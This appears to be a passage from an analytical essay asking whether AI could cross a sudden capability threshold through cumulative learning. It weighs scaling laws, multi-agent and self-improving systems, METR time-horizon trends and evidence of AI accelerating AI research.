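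The weakest part of this view is its sharp line between passing on knowledge and creating it. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), which Gopnik co-wrote, says that language models "are not innovators themselves", but that is no longer true of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a shift from AI that amplifies human culture to AI that generates it, including game strategies, visual art and scientific results. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) also treats generative AI as an independent source of new ideas. Developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, so the models learn from more than what people have written.

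Farrell and colleagues are more convincing about where AI's knowledge came from. AI did inherit most of its knowledge, as Pope's argument requires, but it inherited the recorded part of human culture. People have always passed on a good deal by showing one another, including skills that few ever wrote down, such as how hunters find a seal's breathing hole under the snow.

### Other differences between people and AI

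The comparison with human evolution breaks down in other ways too. Several of the differences could point in either direction:

| Difference | Why change might be gradual | Why change might be sudden |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | AI already has the accurate transmission that early humans lacked | One improvement can reach every copy at once |
| Speed | Going faster doesn't create a threshold | Even steady progress could leave little time to react |
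| Merged experience | Extra copies may add less and less | One network can learn from thousands of copies |
| Deliberate design | Developers look for useful improvements all along | Developers can make big changes that evolution couldn't |
| Dependence on human data | Progress may slow near the limits of what people know | Progress may speed up once AI can do without it |

The clearest difference is that anyone with the file can copy a trained network exactly, whereas a child has to learn everything again. In the simple model of a skill that passes from one learner to the next, this means *p* is 1 and the skill never dies out. But this applies only to copies of the same network. When developers build a new design, they usually have to train it on data, and only part of an older model's knowledge carries over. Perfect copying also can't improve anything by itself, as in Henrich's model.

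Electronic signals travel millions of times faster than signals between neurons. An AI doesn't think faster by anything like the same factor, but even a thousandfold speed-up would compress the 50,000 years or so between the spread of humans out of Africa and the first farms into about 50 years. The change would be just as smooth, but a person could live through all of it. Work that has to wait for a crop to grow or a patient to recover would speed up much less.

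People can't merge their memories, so they have to learn from each other by talking and watching. Developers can run thousands of copies of an AI on different problems and then train one network on all the results. In Henrich's model, group size has a fairly weak effect, since the best of a million learners beats the average by only twice as much as the best of a thousand. But the model assumes that each learner copies a single person. A network that learned chemistry from one copy and law from another might gain far more. Running many copies may not be enough, since the language-model agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) built up a culture only when conditions such as shared artifacts and pressure from their environment were present together.

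Deliberate design mostly favours gradual change, for the reasons Christiano gives. But developers can also abandon a working design for a new one that looks better in theory. Natural selection can't start over like this, because it can only work through animals that survive and breed. Most such attempts by developers probably fail, but one that succeeded could cause a larger jump than evolution could.

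The difference that matters most for Pope's argument is that AI depends on human data, and this dependence may not last. A model that learns by imitating people should become harder to improve as it runs out of things they know. Training it on the output of other models can make the problem worse, because *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* notes that models trained repeatedly on AI-generated data represent the original data less and less accurately.

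Errors can also spread among AIs in ways they wouldn't among people. Kulveit gives an example in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026). In May 2024, Google's AI suggested putting glue in pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, an idea from an 11-year-old Reddit joke. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AIs were soon citing her article as a reason to add an eighth of a cup. People who had to eat the pizza would have dropped the recipe. An AI that practises on problems with checkable answers has a similar safeguard, because a proof or program that doesn't work fails the check no matter how many other models have repeated it.

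## Could AI systems cross a similar threshold by building on their own discoveries?

Pope may be right that AI has already inherited human culture, but people also add to what they inherit. Steven Byrnes replies to Pope in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that progress needs three ingredients: generating ideas and passing them on, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that new ideas can build on old ones without limit. Byrnes thinks Pope's argument covers only the first. A language model can absorb human ideas in bulk and produce more, but a person still has to throw out the bad ones and keep the rest.

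Byrnes gives the example of a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. He expects AIs with all three ingredients to go arbitrarily far beyond human knowledge, much as people today have gone far beyond what the ancient Egyptians knew. In 2025, he judged that public models did not have all three to any significant degree, mainly because they had no good way to make a selection and retain it. If he is right, AI could still have a threshold to cross, even if it has already passed the one Pope describes.

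### Ideas and judgement

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to give an AI an outside test of which ideas to keep. Lean, a language for writing proofs, lets a computer check every step, so an AI can try thousands of proofs and learn from those that pass. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess in a similar way, by playing against itself under rules that determined the winner. As far as Byrnes knew when he wrote his reply, no AI had proved a long-standing conjecture by itself.

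AI has helped solve problems that nobody had solved before, which shows that it can generate ideas people have not had. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Lean's community certified the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has also solved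 two open problems in theoretical physics.

However, Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so it would also accept a correct proof of something trivial. Mathematicians had long since recognized the Riemann hypothesis as important and worked out many results that would follow if it were true.

Byrnes distinguishes between judging an idea by new evidence, such as an experiment, and judging it by discernment, a sense of whether the idea is plausible and fits with everything else. People built nearly all of mathematics without proof-checking software such as Lean, and their discernment improved with practice even when nobody marked their answers. Scientists also need discernment to decide which experiments are worth running. Law, economics and military strategy have no equivalent of Lean, so an AI would depend on discernment much more heavily in those fields.

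The research group Epoch AI tests something close to this by giving models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, and grading the results as it would an employee's. When the researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job in February, the AI failed every task. By October, the leading models averaged 65 per cent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent in November, but that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still averaged 65 per cent. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task.

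In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious weakness in an AI meant to build on its own discoveries. Pope himself says an AI can teach itself only if it is better at telling good outputs from bad than at producing good ones.

METR found similar weaknesses when it asked models to design new tests of AI and to score philosophical arguments. Its staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models scored the arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the newest models' designs were "borderline above the bar", while designs from models a year earlier were clearly below it. AI discernment is therefore weak in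 these areas but improving.

A modest further improvement could matter a great deal. Suppose again that one uncorrected mistake ruins a task, and that an AI makes one on 1 per cent of the steps. The table shows how many steps it could complete with a 50 per cent chance of success, depending on how many of its mistakes it notices and fixes:

| Share of mistakes caught | Steps completed half the time |
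|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| 50 per cent | 138 |
| 81 per cent | 364 |
| 90 per cent | 693 |
| 99 per cent | 6,931 |

Going from 81 to 90 per cent nearly doubles the length of task the AI can manage, and going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by ten. The example optimistically assumes that mistakes are independent, when an AI that misunderstands a problem will probably also misjudge its answer. Still, it shows how steady progress in discernment could sharply increase what an AI can do alone.

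### Can AIs keep what they learn?

Byrnes's main doubt was whether language models could accumulate knowledge. A person who realises a belief is wrong can drop it permanently, and a healthy scientific field removes mistakes from its textbooks before the next generation reads them. A language model can revise its ideas during a conversation, but normally keeps nothing afterwards unless somebody stores the result or uses it in training.

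Developers can get round this by letting AIs write notes for later AIs to read. Notes work well for facts and finished results. Mathematics is again a favourable case, because once a proof has passed Lean's checks, anyone can use the theorem without rereading the proof. A version of the Riemann proof with only 76,000 lines appeared five days after the original, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that computer checks confirmed it too. Notes are less useful for skills, since an AI can read a predecessor's advice on choosing research problems and still choose badly.

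Changing the model's parameters is closer to how a person learns. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a small language model write study notes on a passage, then trained it on those notes. They rewarded it for notes that helped it answer questions without seeing the passage. It got 47 per cent right, compared with 33.5 per cent when the researchers trained it on the passage alone. But the model was bad at accumulating what it learned. When they taught it one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

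Developers can also train a new model on what older ones have written. How much this degrades the new model depends on what happens to the old data. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues compared two policies in 2024. For a simple statistical model, they proved that if each round's output replaces the previous data, the error after *n* rounds is *n* times the error after one. If developers keep all the old data and add the new output to it, the error is at most

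1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times the original error. After ten rounds, that is 1.55 times, compared with ten times under replacement. It never exceeds about 1.64 times, however many rounds there are.

Keeping old data prevents a collapse, but it doesn't make the model better than its first version. To improve the model, someone or something has to pick out the outputs that are better than what came before. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can do this, so models can learn from their own successes. In other fields, building on earlier outputs still depends on judging which ones are better, which is what AIs are weakest at.

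### Experiments with groups and generations

Several experiments have tested whether artificial agents can build on one another's work. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues reviewed the field for Google DeepMind in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024). They concluded that systems of many agents still failed at "compounding innovation", in which using one discovery creates the opportunity for the next.

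They give different reasons for different systems. An agent that learns by trial and error in a small, unchanging world eventually repeats the same actions and stops generating new data. Two agents competing at a game push each other to improve, but the range of useful strategies shrinks as they get better. Agents that copy others can learn faster than they would alone, but they can only copy behaviour that already exists. If inventing takes a lot of effort, they may even copy instead of inventing.

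Later that year, Jonathan Cook, Chris Lu and colleagues reported a more encouraging result. They trained simple agents in generations. Each new agent could watch one from the previous generation but also had to explore for itself. In tasks such as memorising sequences and finding short routes, later generations did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. This is cumulative culture on a small scale, but the tasks were fixed and had a best possible score, so the gains could not have continued forever.

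Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran a similar experiment with language models in 2024. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor could give up resources so that another player would receive twice as much. After each round of games, the six most successful agents survived, and six new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative and richer, while groups of GPT-4o agents did not. Results also varied between runs of the same model. A difference between models in whether groups accumulate anything useful is roughly what one would expect near a threshold, but two models are far too few to locate one.

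The strongest results come from systems that improve computer programs, because programs can be tested automatically. In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming agent that rewrites its own code. It saves working versions in an archive and can start another attempt from any of them. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. It made much less progress without the archive, when it always had to continue from the latest version. The experiment ended after those 80 rounds, so it can't show whether the gains would have continued. The underlying language model never changed, so the gains came from the agent finding better ways to use the same model.

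Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, had language models propose changes to programs and kept the ones that scored best. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It also sped up a component used in training Gemini, Google's language model, by 23 per cent. This shortened Gemini's training by only 1 per cent, because the component accounted for a small part of the training time. AlphaEvolve had improved the process that produces AI systems, but by far too little to set off a chain reaction of further improvements.

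These systems had all three of Byrnes's ingredients, but only for problems that a computer could score. That supports his claim that the combination is powerful. It also suggests that AI may acquire the full set one field at a time, starting with those with the best automatic checks. That would be a more gradual change than crossing a single threshold.

### Model size and brain size

AI models have already grown several times by as large a factor as separates a chimpanzee's brain from ours, without the leap in capability that the brain-size version of the threshold argument predicts. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 alone multiplied the number of parameters by 117, which is about four successive increases by a factor of 3.3, the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size.

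Each of those steps should have brought only a small improvement in predicting text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's average prediction error, or loss, was roughly proportional to *N*^(−0.076), where *N* is the number of parameters. The rule held from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, provided that data and training time weren't in short supply. Making a model 3.3 times larger therefore lowers its loss by about 9 per cent, and making it 117 times larger lowers it by about 30 per cent. GPT-3 could nonetheless do things that GPT-2 mostly couldn't, such as picking up a new task from a few examples. So a smooth change in loss can bring new abilities, but the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was far smaller than the difference between an ape and a person.

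Even if brains have a size threshold, there is little reason to expect one for AI at the same number of connections. Defenders of the brain-size version could reply that AI has yet to reach the critical size. A parameter is more like a synapse than a neuron, and the unofficial figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is about 1 per cent of the 150 trillion synapses that Bente Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated for the human neocortex in 2003. But a model with far fewer parameters than a chimpanzee has synapses can already write essays and computer programs, so the two kinds of connection are not equivalent.

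In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the next critical step might take either a model three or four times larger or an entirely different design and a decade of research. The first possibility is hard to rule out, but as a prediction it has already failed several times. It is also hard to test on the latest models, because the leading companies rarely publish the sizes of their models.

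Changes in training may matter more than size. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, trained to work through problems at length before answering. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single capabilities index, finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. This speedup fits the missing-ingredient account better than the scale account, but the scores don't show an abrupt leap. The first reasoning model scored about 137, and the best model seven months later scored about 147.

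### AI that speeds up AI research

The most important way an AI could build on its own discoveries is by improving AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares give this as another possible source of a threshold, since better AIs could build still better ones. Christiano expected mediocre AIs to help with research well before such a threshold, and they now do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. The success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code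 that runs a finished model for its users.

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so these figures don't measure improvement in the agents alone. Success would have risen even with the same model if researchers learned which tasks suit an agent, but the figures understate the improvement if researchers started handing over harder tasks. The agents also did little high-level planning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Most of their work was coding, running tests and fixing problems, so people still decided much of what to try.

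In a survey that posed a hypothetical trade-off, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30 per cent of the team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep the agents. This is good evidence that the agents are useful, but it doesn't establish how much faster AI is improving as a result.

METR tried to measure this at Anthropic, using internal data the company shared. It found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AIs improve their successors.) But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found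 most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The shape of the acceleration depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz says that public models alone could show a single step up when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same rate of progress before and after. Including the company's unreleased models makes the trend line steeper. A steeper line suggests a feedback loop, whereas a single step would look more like a discontinuity.

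Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, sees the main question as whether that loop can keep speeding up without extra computing power. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces better AI. He concludes that the first link is much stronger than he had thought. He is less sure of the second, because researchers need computing power to run experiments, no matter how many AIs are available to design them.

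The second link can determine whether the loop fades or accelerates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI gets 10 per cent better and this adds 30 per cent to research labour. If a shortage of computing power limits the gain in effective research to 9 per cent, the next improvement in AI might be 8 per cent, and the loop will fade. If the gain is 15 per cent, the next improvement might be 13 per cent, and the loop will accelerate. The AIs are equally good at research in both cases, so a threshold could depend as much on the supply of chips as on the AI itself.

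Davidson thinks METR's findings make accelerating progress more likely, but he says it "could go either way". He adds that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without a runaway loop, and he doubts society could cope with that.

### What a smooth trend can show

Yudkowsky and Soares began their argument with METR's graph of the tasks AI can complete, which plots each model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. According to METR (2026), the best horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues now estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The horizon grows a little more than threefold a year at the older rate and tenfold at the newer one. The best public models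 reach 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because realistic errors in the human times could more than double them or reduce them by more than half.

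Whether the trend is smooth also depends on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader objection that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. Without equal units, a graph could hide a leap in ability or show one that didn't happen.

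Performance on real work is much less impressive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the entrepreneur and writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. One such estimate for September gives AI a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which would be about 12 minutes, and finds that the gap is growing. Some of the gap may exist because researchers give agents unclear or impossible tasks, but most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and real work often doesn't.

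Individual models do depart from the trend. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. The best model at the time managed about five hours. Within weeks, another model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, the best public result was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though on a different set of tasks.

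That jump is small by the standard AI Impacts uses for discontinuities. Going from five to 12 hours would have taken about nine months at the old rate but took two and a half months, so the new model arrived roughly six months early. But that standard is strange for a quantity that grows this fast. Even an overnight jump from five hours to a 40-year career would equal only about eight years of progress at the old rate, short of the ten years that AI Impacts treats as rare. So AI could change the world abruptly without a large discontinuity on this graph.

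People who expect a threshold also expect a smooth trend before it. In Fermi's pile, *k* rose steadily as workers added layers, with no kink at 1. The same would be true of an AI that gradually got better at catching its own mistakes. Smooth progress therefore neither supports nor rules out a threshold, because people who expect no threshold predict it too.

Smooth progress is slight evidence against a threshold that could have come at any time. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a threshold, equally likely to fall at any point in 20 doublings of the time horizon. The horizon doubled nearly five times between March 2025 and November 2026. If nothing resembling a threshold appeared in that period, the chance that one lies ahead falls only to about 43 per cent. Five doublings of smooth progress are much stronger evidence against a prediction that the leap would come within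 those five.

The recent acceleration is equally ambiguous. A feedback loop would shorten the doubling time, but so would more spending on chips or better training on tasks with checkable answers. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to measure Byrnes's missing ingredients directly, by testing how well AIs judge work that can't be checked automatically and how much of their learning carries over to their successors.

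Byrnes himself doubts that the full set will arrive in a single training run and expects a more gradual transition, perhaps lasting a couple of years. If the current doubling time held for two years, the time horizon would grow about a hundredfold, from 27 hours to more than a year of full-time work.
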